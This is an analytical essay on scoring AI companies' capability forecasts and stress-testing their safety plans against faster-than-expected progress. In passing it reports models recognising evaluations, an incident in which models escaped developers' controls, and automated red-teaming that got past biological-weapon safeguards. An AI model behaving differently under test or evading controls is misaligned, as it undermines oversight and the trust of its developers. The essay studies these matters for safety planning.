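In March 2025, Anthropic answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. In a summary on its website, it wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on their own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment through digital connections.

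Anthropic (2025) used weaker wording in its formal submission, telling the government that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This describes a possibility and covers a longer period. Anthropic also stated without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. The website attributed its date to a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but he had written there only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

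In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt argued in November 2025 that this was an official prediction. He noted that Anthropic had repeated the date elsewhere, and that Jack Clark, one of its founders, had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Greenblatt thought it fair to attribute the prediction to Anthropic itself, though many employees might disagree with it.

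A judge needs a defined event, a date and a probability to score a prediction. Anthropic had given a date and a loose description of the event, so Greenblatt worked out what powerful AI should be able to do:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people could
- do virtually all the remote scientific research at any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
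- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. Anthropic didn't give a probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%, though he noted that words like "could" might mean only 25% or so. His own estimate was about 6%, because the trends he examined pointed to much slower progress and he thought breakthroughs big enough to change them came about once a decade.

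The missing probability makes a large difference to the score. A common measure, the Brier score, gives a forecast a penalty of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast of powerful AI by the deadline | Penalty if it arrives | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% ("we expect") | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% ("could emerge") | 0.56 | 0.06 |
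| 6% (Greenblatt) | 0.88 | 0.004 |

If powerful AI does not arrive by the predicted date, Anthropic's stronger wording will receive four times the penalty of its weaker wording. The company never chose between the two, so nobody can give it a single score.

### Where the prediction stands

As of December 2026, Greenblatt's deadline is seven months away, so it is too early to call the prediction false, but there is no public evidence that it has come true. In early November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research staff. A stronger internal model could fulfil the prediction before outsiders knew about it, because Anthropic never said that powerful AI would be on sale by the deadline.

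It may also be unclear in July whether the prediction came true. If AI can do virtually all AI research by then but not most office work, the prediction will not have fully come true, but it will not be clearly false by Greenblatt's test. Greenblatt treated automating AI research as the minimum that Anthropic had predicted, so this ability is the most useful one to check first.

Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. Extrapolating METR's trend, he had expected a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of the year. By February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though Planned Obsolescence (2026), a METR employee's blog, gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Greenblatt also expected AI to make engineers at AI companies about 1.75 times as productive by December. Anthropic's staff have since estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times,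 though only in informal polls.

Greenblatt also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what would have to happen in 2026. On that timeline, AI would make engineers five times as fast by September and do virtually all research engineering by December. The staff polls are consistent with the September milestone, but nothing public shows that AI has reached the December one. Greenblatt had said in advance that he would raise his probability from 6% to perhaps 15% if engineers were about three times as fast by June and AI was usually completing tasks of several weeks. Anthropic published no comparable milestones that would have let outsiders test its view before the deadline.

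### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI's goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028 are harder to classify. Altman presented them as aims. Greenblatt quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as "anticipating this progress", which sounds like a prediction, and as calling the dates "our internal goals", which makes them targets. Pachocki added that "this is currently how we plan and organize", so they are also planning dates, and warned that they might be quite wrong.

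In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company relied on its own measurements, which showed that agents were succeeding more often at tasks of several lengths. They also showed that, in the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, but an outside judge would still want to know how much was too much and how often the system had to succeed.

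Meeting a target is also weaker evidence of a company's forecasting skill than a correct prediction would be, because OpenAI could move staff and computing power to the project if it fell behind, while a forecaster who only watches events cannot. OpenAI's success with the first goal is also fairly weak evidence that it will meet the second. According to Fortune (2026), the 2028 system would be able to set its own research questions, but OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced.

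A company can even be right to miss a target. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough, and it paused some training in the summer of 2026 for this reason. If a similar pause delayed the automated researcher until 2029, OpenAI would miss its target but might deserve praise. A Brier score could not account for this, but it would be a fair way to score a separate statement such as "we think there is a 60% chance that we will build this by March 2028, allowing for pauses".

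Scoring a planning date as a prediction would penalize a developer for being careful. If a developer prepares early because it estimates a 10% chance of danger, it should be judged on whether that estimate was reasonable and whether the potential harm from being late justified preparing early.

### Goals with a stated confidence

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes closer to combining a target with a prediction. Several of its safety goals have had both a target date and a statement of how confident the company was of meeting them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the outcomes.

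| Goal | Stated confidence | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on keeping customer data for safety work | High | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | High | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Find ways past its safeguards at least as well as outside testers | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Check training and models against Claude's constitution | High for some parts, moderate for others | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |

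The third goal concerned red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with the people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for getting past its safeguards against biological weapons. Across eight questions and three versions of the safeguards, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The automated system took one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. Anthropic judged the outcome itself, but it had chosen the basic test in February, before it knew the result.

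The fourth goal, about the document that describes how Claude should behave, is harder to score. Anthropic tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Stopping the checks may have been sensible, but someone scoring the company's confidence would have to decide how much of the goal it had achieved. Leaving out retired goals would overstate the company's success.

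The same applies to goals whose dates have moved. Anthropic postponed the first phase of one security project from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on a more urgent security goal. A fair scorer would count this as a miss against the original date, even if the change improved security.

Anthropic's goals would be easier to score if it replaced "moderate confidence" with a number, though a few goals would still provide little evidence. It would take roughly 40 comparable goals to distinguish a company that succeeds 75% of the time from one that succeeds 60%.

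The dates are mainly a management tool. In the current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) describes the goals as a "forcing function" to make departments work together. It decided against a new dated goal on data retention because other internal processes would provide enough pressure. A date chosen to create pressure may be earlier than the date staff expect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that such goals fall short of commitments and that "we need new words for things". A stated probability for each date would at least show outsiders how much to rely on it.

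### Claims made to be judged

Independent forecasters often publish claims that are easier to score. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

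Todd applied the same test to his own forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges and the other two were much too slow. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, with a computer-checked proof, so that forecast's Brier penalty is 0.86.

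According to Todd, it would have been wise to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Anthropic's date for powerful AI, "early 2027", was about two years away when the company published it. If it also took one to three times as long as promised, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031. That range is too wide to help much in setting a deadline, and Todd's rule may not hold over longer periods.

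The size of the errors also depends on which forecasts are included. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about AI benchmarks at the end of 2025 were mostly good. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and AI reached 40.7%. The only large underestimate was 20 percentage points, on a test of hacking skills. The larger errors in Todd's account come partly from forecasts for 2026, when progress was faster.

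The AI Futures Project has graded its own *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. Meanwhile, their forecasts moved earlier; the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

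In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts can be judged because each has a defined event, a date and a probability, although "probably" in the first means only that the chance is above 50%.

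Lifland and colleagues also disclosed that one of their forecasts had missed badly. They estimated that AI was now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If the new estimate is right, the model was probably wrong, and they listed possible reasons.

The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. This is reasonable, since the authors want companies to slow down and should not lose credit if that happens. But the authors would need to say how long a pause has to be before the forecast no longer counts. Otherwise, they and their critics could disagree about whether to score it.

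### What regulators and investors ask for

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to make something close to a scorable prediction. Under the code's safety and security chapter, they divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

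A probability distribution would work well for both scoring and planning, because it would include the small chance of an early arrival. A range such as "2027 to 2029" cannot be scored unless the developer also says how likely the date is to fall inside it. The phrase "reasonably foresee" leaves open whether the developer should give the date it thinks most likely or the earliest one it considers realistic. The EU's AI Office could ask for both dates. It is better placed than outsiders to score the predictions, because it receives the developers' full frameworks, while the public may see only summaries.

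American securities law distinguishes less between these kinds of statement. Its definition of a "forward-looking statement" covers financial projections, management's plans and objectives, and the assumptions behind them. Publicly traded companies get some protection from lawsuits over such statements if they include meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so the protection did not cover the filing in which Anthropic disclosed that it had met its automated-research threshold.

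In 2015, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in an offering document is not false simply because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. The ruling gives companies a reason to write "we believe" or "may", and to list many things that could go wrong. Such wording can warn investors about a risk, but it rarely gives them a probability they could later check.

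### Why the label matters to a company

A bold prediction helps a company when it wants other people to act. Anthropic's March 2025 submission asked the government to tighten export controls on chips and to help build 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. Both requests seemed more urgent if powerful AI was less than two years away. Predicting an early date can also attract investors and staff. These incentives are a reason to ask how likely Anthropic thinks its prediction is and what evidence it has, but they do not show that the company was insincere.

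A company risks less by calling a belief a goal or an assumption than by calling it a prediction. If the belief turns out to be wrong, the company can say that the goal was ambitious or that the assumption was cautious. Critics add to this incentive if they mock failed predictions and ignore vague ones. Greenblatt took a better approach by giving Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, while insisting that it should admit the error if the prediction fails.

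Anthropic's current language is more cautious than it was in 2025. Its October 2026 roadmap calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its AI could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. This claim is a poor prediction because it is compatible with a fairly low probability and would not be false if neither had happened by summer 2027, but the date is reasonable for planning.

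### Whether the safeguards match the dates

Anthropic expects to achieve most of its roadmap goals by the time AI can automate research in this way. Several are due by mid-January 2027, including central records of its AI development and automated investigations of attacks. But its main security goal, a broad set of improvements to protect its models from theft and tampering, is not due until 1 July. If such AI arrives in early 2027, this protection could be several months late.

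To get a rough idea of the risk from the AI Futures Project's forecast, suppose there is a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, spread evenly over the year, and no chance that it will arrive sooner. By 1 July, the chance that it has arrived is 30%. Under the newsvendor rule, it makes sense to wait until then to have safeguards ready only if being a month late is no more than about 2.3 times as bad as being a month early. If it is nine times as bad, the safeguards should be ready by the beginning of March.

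Anthropic may not be able to meet an earlier date. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within "the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolation soon. If a safeguard won't be ready by the forecast date, the company can still reduce the danger by delaying the models that need it.

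OpenAI's dates are harder to check against its safeguards. In September 2026, it wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that it could not assume safety work would keep pace. In the same document, it repeated its March 2028 goal for an automated researcher but gave no date for the safeguards such a system would need. OpenAI could publish its estimate of the chance that it will build the researcher earlier than planned, and a date by which each major safeguard should be ready.

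## Stress-testing an assumption

Planners test an assumption by supposing it is false and working out whether the plan would still work. If it would, the assumption matters little. Otherwise, they have found a weakness to fix, even if they never learn how likely the failure was. A forecaster's past predictions show how far to trust the next one, but a planning assumption can't be judged this way because it may be sound even if the event it describes never happens.

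### Beyond the design basis

Nuclear engineers build each plant to withstand a chosen set of events, such as an earthquake or a flood of a certain size, known as the plant's design basis. This gives the engineers a definite target, but it also introduces a permissive assumption that nothing much worse will happen.

That assumption failed in March 2011 at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, an investigation report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the tsunami heights that the plant's operator, TEPCO, had considered.

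| Tsunami height | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|
| 3.1 m | The original design, based on a wave at a nearby port in 1960 |
| 5.5 m | The highest wave the seawalls could stop |
| 6.1 m | TEPCO's new estimate in 2009 |
| About 15 m | A trial calculation between 2007 and 2009 |
| 14–15 m | The largest wave in 2011, measured at its furthest point inland |

The original figure came from the historical record, which contained little about tsunamis near the site. The designers treated this lack of data as support for a low figure, although huge earthquakes had struck similar parts of the Pacific rim in 1960 and 1964. After the 2009 estimate, TEPCO raised the motors of some cooling pumps but did nothing to protect the emergency generators from flooding.

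In the trial calculation, a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima produced a wave that flooded the main buildings. TEPCO asked Japan's society of civil engineers to review the model behind it, and the review was still going on when the real wave came. The review was a reasonable way to decide whether 15 metres was a good forecast, but TEPCO could have studied what such a wave would do to the plant without waiting for the result. For example, two of the emergency generators appear to have survived the flood but were useless because water had ruined their electrical equipment in a basement. An engineer could have found that weakness from a floor plan, without knowing anything about earthquakes.

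The same flood defeated the plant's first three layers of protection because they all depended on the site staying dry. Several arguments in a safety case can likewise depend on one assumption about testing. The fuel melted in three reactors. One generator at Unit 6 kept working, and staff later connected it to Unit 5. Both units were safely cold within nine days, though it helped that neither was running when the earthquake struck.

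Since the accident, regulators have paid more attention to events beyond the design basis. European regulators ran stress tests on their reactors in 2011 and 2012, looking for "cliff edges", where a slightly worse flood or earthquake would disable a plant's safety systems. The IAEA recommends re-examining hazards periodically and taking interim measures promptly. Many countries have also added equipment to help plants survive a long loss of power and cooling, even if the cause is something nobody foresaw.

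### Severe scenarios that are not forecasts

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large banks against a severe recession that it is not predicting. In the severe scenario of its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), share prices fall by about 58% in nine months, house prices fall by 30%, and unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%. The document also includes a baseline scenario, close to the average view of private forecasters, in which unemployment peaks at 4.6%. It says repeatedly that its scenarios are not forecasts, and a reader who sees both is unlikely to mistake the severe one for what the central bank expects.

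The test is meant to show whether the banks could keep lending. *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"* reports that the 32 banks together would lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined ratio of top-quality capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. This is useful information about the banks even if no recession comes.

The Federal Reserve generally makes the scenario harsher when the economy is growing or asset prices have risen. Banks can most easily build up capital at such times, though a forecaster might well become more optimistic. The Federal Reserve, not the banks, chooses the scenario, and it normally uses the results to help set how much capital each bank must hold. In February, however, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to leave those requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on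 its models.

AI developers mostly choose their own stress tests. A company that picks its growth scenario after seeing how its safeguards are progressing can always pick one that those safeguards would pass. It would be better to fix the scenario's severity in advance, or let an outside body choose it.

The British government uses "reasonable worst-case scenarios" to plan for emergencies. Its National Risk Register describes these as the worst plausible form of each risk, excluding highly unlikely variations, and says they are not predictions. Planning only for "reasonable" scenarios limits the cost of preparing, but officials must decide what is too unlikely to plan for.

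The register's 2017 edition considered an influenza pandemic that could kill up to 750,000 people in Britain, but for other new infectious diseases it considered only up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people there. The influenza scenario was severe enough, but it tested plans for a different disease, and those plans gave too little attention to stopping the spread. In 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended considering a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single worst case for each risk. The government tested its pandemic plans again in autumn 2025 in a national simulation called Exercise Pegasus.

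A scenario can also do harm if people forget its purpose. Climate researchers developed one called RCP8.5 to explore a future with very high greenhouse gas emissions, in which coal use grows about fivefold by 2100. Scientists, officials and journalists often called it "business as usual", which made it sound like the likely result of current policies. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading and that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

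Studies that use RCP8.5 as a forecast will probably overstate future damage. Using it this way can also discredit it as a stress test. An engineer designing a sea wall to last until 2100 may still have good reason to test the design against RCP8.5, but could now face the objection that the scenario has been debunked. A developer that publishes a scenario with very fast AI progress can reduce the risk of similar confusion by publishing its central forecast beside it.

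### Assumption-based planning

The American research organisation RAND developed a general method for finding and testing assumptions while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

1. **Find the important assumptions.** These are the assumptions that Dewar (2002), in *Assumption-based planning*, calls load-bearing.
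2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers.
3. **Choose signposts.** These should show clearly that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable, and should be hard to fake.
4. **Take shaping actions.** These are attempts to control whether the assumption fails, usually by keeping it true.
5. **Take hedging actions.** These prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

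The hardest assumptions to find are those that nobody has written down. Dewar and colleagues identified 23 assumptions behind one Army plan, eight of which were unstated. One was that American long-range weapons would work against the enemy. To find such assumptions, they suggest taking each action the organisation plans and asking what would have to be true of the world for that action to be the right choice.

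Planners look for vulnerabilities by asking what *could* happen, which is easily confused with what *will* happen. For the Army project, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to guess the Army's role. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. The questions showed which changes the experts thought could matter, without anyone having to predict them.

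Dewar and colleagues illustrate the last three steps with the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract natural gas. The project rested on the assumption that gas prices would stay high, but they could fall if relations between the Soviet Union and the West improved and Europe began buying more Soviet gas. Shell's planners treated the rise of certain reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev, as a signpost. As a hedge, the company cut the cost of the platform and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. It also tried to shape the future by developing a cleaner petrol that it could sell for more.

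The Shell story is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Shell made these plans before RAND published its five steps, and the account comes from Peter Schwartz, who had led Shell's scenario planning. Books about strategy also seldom mention companies that hedged against something that never happened. Dewar and colleagues admit that following one plan over time cannot prove a planning method works unless there is a competing plan to compare it with.

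The method still requires forecasts. If planners find too many vulnerable assumptions to deal with, Dewar and colleagues tell them to rank the assumptions by importance multiplied by the chance of failing. Rough estimates are often enough, since planners only need to know which assumptions deserve attention first.

### A worked test: safeguards after a warning

Many scaling policies rely on the assumption that a developer can build the necessary safeguards in the time between a warning and real danger. The test below uses illustrative numbers, not any company's actual schedule.

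Suppose a developer expects 12 months between the warning and the danger. It needs one month to confirm the result and decide what to do, which leaves 11 months to build safeguards. If AI progress is twice as fast as planned, the danger comes after six months, which leaves five for building. At four times the planned rate, it comes after three months, which leaves two. The method is the same as in the earlier calculation of testing intervals, but here it is used to find which safeguards would be late.

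| Safeguard | Time to build | Planned rate | 2x | 4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks on customers | 1 month | On time | On time | On time |
| Filters for dangerous requests | 4 months | On time | On time | 2 months late |
| An isolated network for research models | 9 months | On time | 4 months late | 7 months late |
| Protection against theft by the most capable states | 18 months | 7 months late | 13 months late | 16 months late |

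The last row shows that the plan fails even if growth is exactly as expected. A developer that waits for the warning before starting on protection against theft will finish seven months late, and a better growth forecast would not solve this problem.

Delays are also riskier when progress is fast. If AI advances at four times the planned rate, it will progress as much during the network's seven-month delay as the developer had expected in 28 months. By the time the network is ready, it could have to contain a far stronger model than it was built for.

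The developer can also turn the test around and ask how fast growth would have to be before each safeguard was late. If a safeguard takes b months to build, it will be late once growth exceeds

12 / (b + 1)

times the planned rate. The limit is 6x for the customer checks, 2.4x for the filters, 1.2x for the isolated network and about 0.6x for the protection against theft. The network is therefore the one to worry about most among the safeguards that looked safe, because growth only slightly above the planned rate would make it late. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before makes such an error easy to imagine.

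Fourfold growth is above the whole range of METR's estimates, but it is still worth testing because faster growth is not the only way to lose time. If the tests miss the first signs of danger and the warning comes halfway through the 12-month buffer, the developer has only five months for building even at the planned rate, the same as if growth had doubled. If growth has also doubled, the developer has two months, as in the 4x column. A developer that tests its assumptions only one at a time will miss that two fairly ordinary failures can leave as little time as one extreme one.

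AI might speed up work on safeguards too. To finish the isolated network on time, the developer would have to build it 1.8 times as fast as planned if growth doubled, and 4.5 times as fast if growth quadrupled. The second figure is more than four because the month needed to confirm the result and make a decision does not shrink. If the board could decide in a week, that figure would fall to about 3.3. Preparing the decision in advance may therefore be one of the easiest improvements.

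The next step is to choose a signpost for the isolated network. Measured growth above 1.2 times the planned rate is an obvious choice, but METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows how hard this would be to detect in time. The developer could get a clearer signal by comparing each new model's scores with a forecast written beforehand, and by checking whether the network's construction was on schedule.

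Dewar and colleagues offer a test for whether an action can wait. Planners first ask whether they will still have time to complete the action once they see signs that the assumption is failing. If not, they ask whether they could complete it quickly enough to help after the assumption has failed. If the answer to both is no, they should consider acting now. The isolated network and the protection against theft cannot wait, but the customer checks can, since they take only a month.

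At double the planned rate, the developer must start work on the network four months before the warning to have it ready in time. At four times the planned rate, the lead time is seven months. Nobody knows when the warning will come, so in practice the developer must start now. Starting early is a hedging action, and the developer can limit its cost by first doing the parts that take longest, such as ordering equipment and designing the system.

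The developer has an unusually strong shaping action because it controls how fast it trains its own models. If it stops short of the dangerous level until the safeguards are ready, the assumption stays true at any growth rate. In the table, that pause would last up to 16 months. The directors can ask today whether the company could afford this, and they should not rely on a pause if it couldn't. A pause also wouldn't stop a rival from reaching the dangerous level first, so the developer would still need defences against other companies' models.

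Developers have tested parts of such plans. For example, OpenAI has attacked its own isolated research systems, which tests an existing safeguard but not whether the next one would be ready in time. To test that, staff could simulate a surprise warning and record how long it took to confirm the result, reach the people with authority and stop a training run. In OpenAI's September incident, a job ran for two and a half hours after a person began checking it, which provided one such measurement by accident.

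### How developers compare with older industries

In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer made the most direct criticism of developers on this point in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They examined the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and concluded that none met the basic standards of a mature industry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, published the analysis as the view of the three writers.

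Their main complaint is that mature industries assume they have missed something important, while AI developers mostly guard against dangers they can already describe. Meta, for example, considered a catastrophic scenario only if it could identify a causal path to the harm and simulate part of it. Failing to find such a path is some evidence of safety, but it does not show that none exists. TEPCO's planners similarly treated a lack of tsunami records as reassuring.

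Collman and colleagues also object that the policies allow for false alarms but not for missed dangers. OpenAI's policy at the time called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, which assumed that a smaller increase would not give a model a dangerous ability. Collman and colleagues wanted developers to estimate the chance that a test misses a danger, the chance that a safeguard fails, and the risk that remains. They note that NASA often publishes its estimated chance of catastrophic failure along with the level of risk at which it would stop.

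They also observe that Anthropic originally promised in its policy to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause. By March 2025 Anthropic had removed that promise, although it still said it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate. This matters for the worked test because, in RAND's terms, Anthropic had kept a shaping action but dropped its commitment to the hedge that would make the action affordable.

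All five companies' documents were early versions, and at least three companies have since replaced theirs. Some of the criticism is therefore out of date, but the complaint about missing probabilities still applies to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

Developers can reply that older industries learned from accidents and near misses, and that AI has no comparable record of failures. Collman and colleagues concede that good risk management usually takes decades of trial and error. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments that act too early, on poor evidence, may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Experience with bridges or reactors also doesn't prepare engineers for models that recognise they are in a test, which Bengio and colleagues say now happens more often and has made testing before release harder.

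This is a good reason not to expect AI developers to produce probabilities as reliable as those for aircraft parts. Collman and colleagues reply that even a rough guess is informative, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. They are right that a guess is better than no estimate, provided the developer explains how it reached the number, because a precise figure based on little evidence could otherwise give false comfort.

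The lack of failure data is a much weaker excuse for not running stress tests. A developer can ask what happens if growth doubles without a record of past failures, just as TEPCO could have identified the risk of keeping electrical equipment in a basement before a 15-metre wave hit. Having data did not prevent the Fukushima accident either, because the plant's designers relied on a short local record and gave too little weight to earthquakes elsewhere. AI developers can avoid the same mistake by testing their plans against incidents at other companies. For example, after OpenAI's models escaped their controls in July 2026, every other developer had a concrete case to test on its own systems.

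Collman and colleagues argue that developers should stop any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits, and they expect an honest estimate to show that continued scaling is reckless. A stress test shows what would happen if an assumption failed, but not how likely the failure is, so it cannot settle whether scaling is reckless. It can show that a plan would leave a dangerous model unprotected for months under conditions that most people on both sides of that dispute consider plausible. The developer would then have to change the plan or explain why it accepts that risk.

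## Revising assumptions and the commitments built on them

A forecaster should update a forecast whenever relevant evidence arrives. If a new benchmark result raises the chance of automated AI research by 2028 from 40% to 43%, the forecaster should say 43%, which takes almost no effort. Changing a planning assumption is harder because other people have already acted on it. A security team that has ordered equipment for a 2028 deadline can't reorder it every time the forecast changes. Planners therefore usually keep an assumption until a signpost appears or a review date arrives.

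Planners can use the newsvendor rule to estimate roughly how large a change should be before they act on it. In the earlier example, being a month late was nine times as bad as being a month early, and the developer planned to have its safeguards ready by month 15. Suppose that changing this plan would be as bad as being ready two months early. If a new forecast of the same shape moves the best date to month 14, the average loss from keeping the old plan is equivalent to only about 0.1 months of early readiness, so the developer should keep it. If the best date moves five months earlier, to month 10, the loss is about 3.5 months, and the developer should change the plan. If the best date instead moves five months later, to month 20, the loss is only about 1.4 months, so the developer should keep the plan even though the shift is just as large.

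Planners who keep an assumption that no longer holds go on spending money on an outdated plan, and their staff may start looking for ways around it. Planners can also drop an assumption too easily, because the pressure to drop it is strongest when it starts to constrain them. A cautious assumption has little effect on a company until it requires the company to delay a product, which is also when it starts to protect people. Cost can be a good reason to revise an assumption, since it is part of the formula, but only if it is higher than the planners expected when they adopted the assumption. If a developer always knew that a safeguard would delay its launch, the delay gives it no new reason to revise.

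### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the second group.

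*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains that the new policy keeps Anthropic's existing safeguards but changes its approach to future ones. The old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

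Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, led the rewrite. His explanation and Anthropic's announcement describe three assumptions that had failed.

| Assumption | Why it mattered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tests would show when a model became dangerous | Anthropic would know when to strengthen its safeguards | Models approached the thresholds, but tests could not settle whether they had crossed them |
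| Evidence of danger would create political will | Governments and other companies would adopt similar limits | American policy shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth |
| The strongest safeguards could be ready in time | Anthropic would not need a very long pause | Anthropic concluded that some might be impossible for one company to build alone |

Biology shows how the first two failures were connected. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In May 2025 the company turned on stronger safeguards as a precaution. According to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence of high risk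 more than nine months later, so it had little to persuade governments or competitors with.

The third failure concerned protection against hackers backed by powerful states. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the protection by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar to a pause.

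These failures do not all support dropping the promise. If tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, a company can treat it as dangerous until it has better evidence, as Anthropic did in May 2025. A shortage of safeguards is the situation in which Anthropic had promised to pause. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends mostly on a prediction about competitors. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but dropped the promise partly because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

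Karnofsky said the main reason for the rewrite was to fix flaws in the policy's design. He did not present it as a response to sudden bad news, and he considered the lack of political will old news by then.

### The argument against binding commitments

Karnofsky's general argument is that a binding commitment helps only if its authors anticipate the future well. If they choose the right rule, it will be harder for the company to do the wrong thing later. If they choose the wrong rule, it will be harder to do the right thing. Let p be the chance that a rule will still be right when it applies, G the benefit of being bound by a right rule, and L the harm of being bound by a wrong one. A company should bind itself if

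p > L / (G + L)

If a wrong rule does twice as much harm as a right rule does good, the company should be more than two thirds confident before committing. Karnofsky had very low confidence that he could specify in advance when a pause by one company would be a good idea, because that would depend on the political climate and on which evidence people found convincing.

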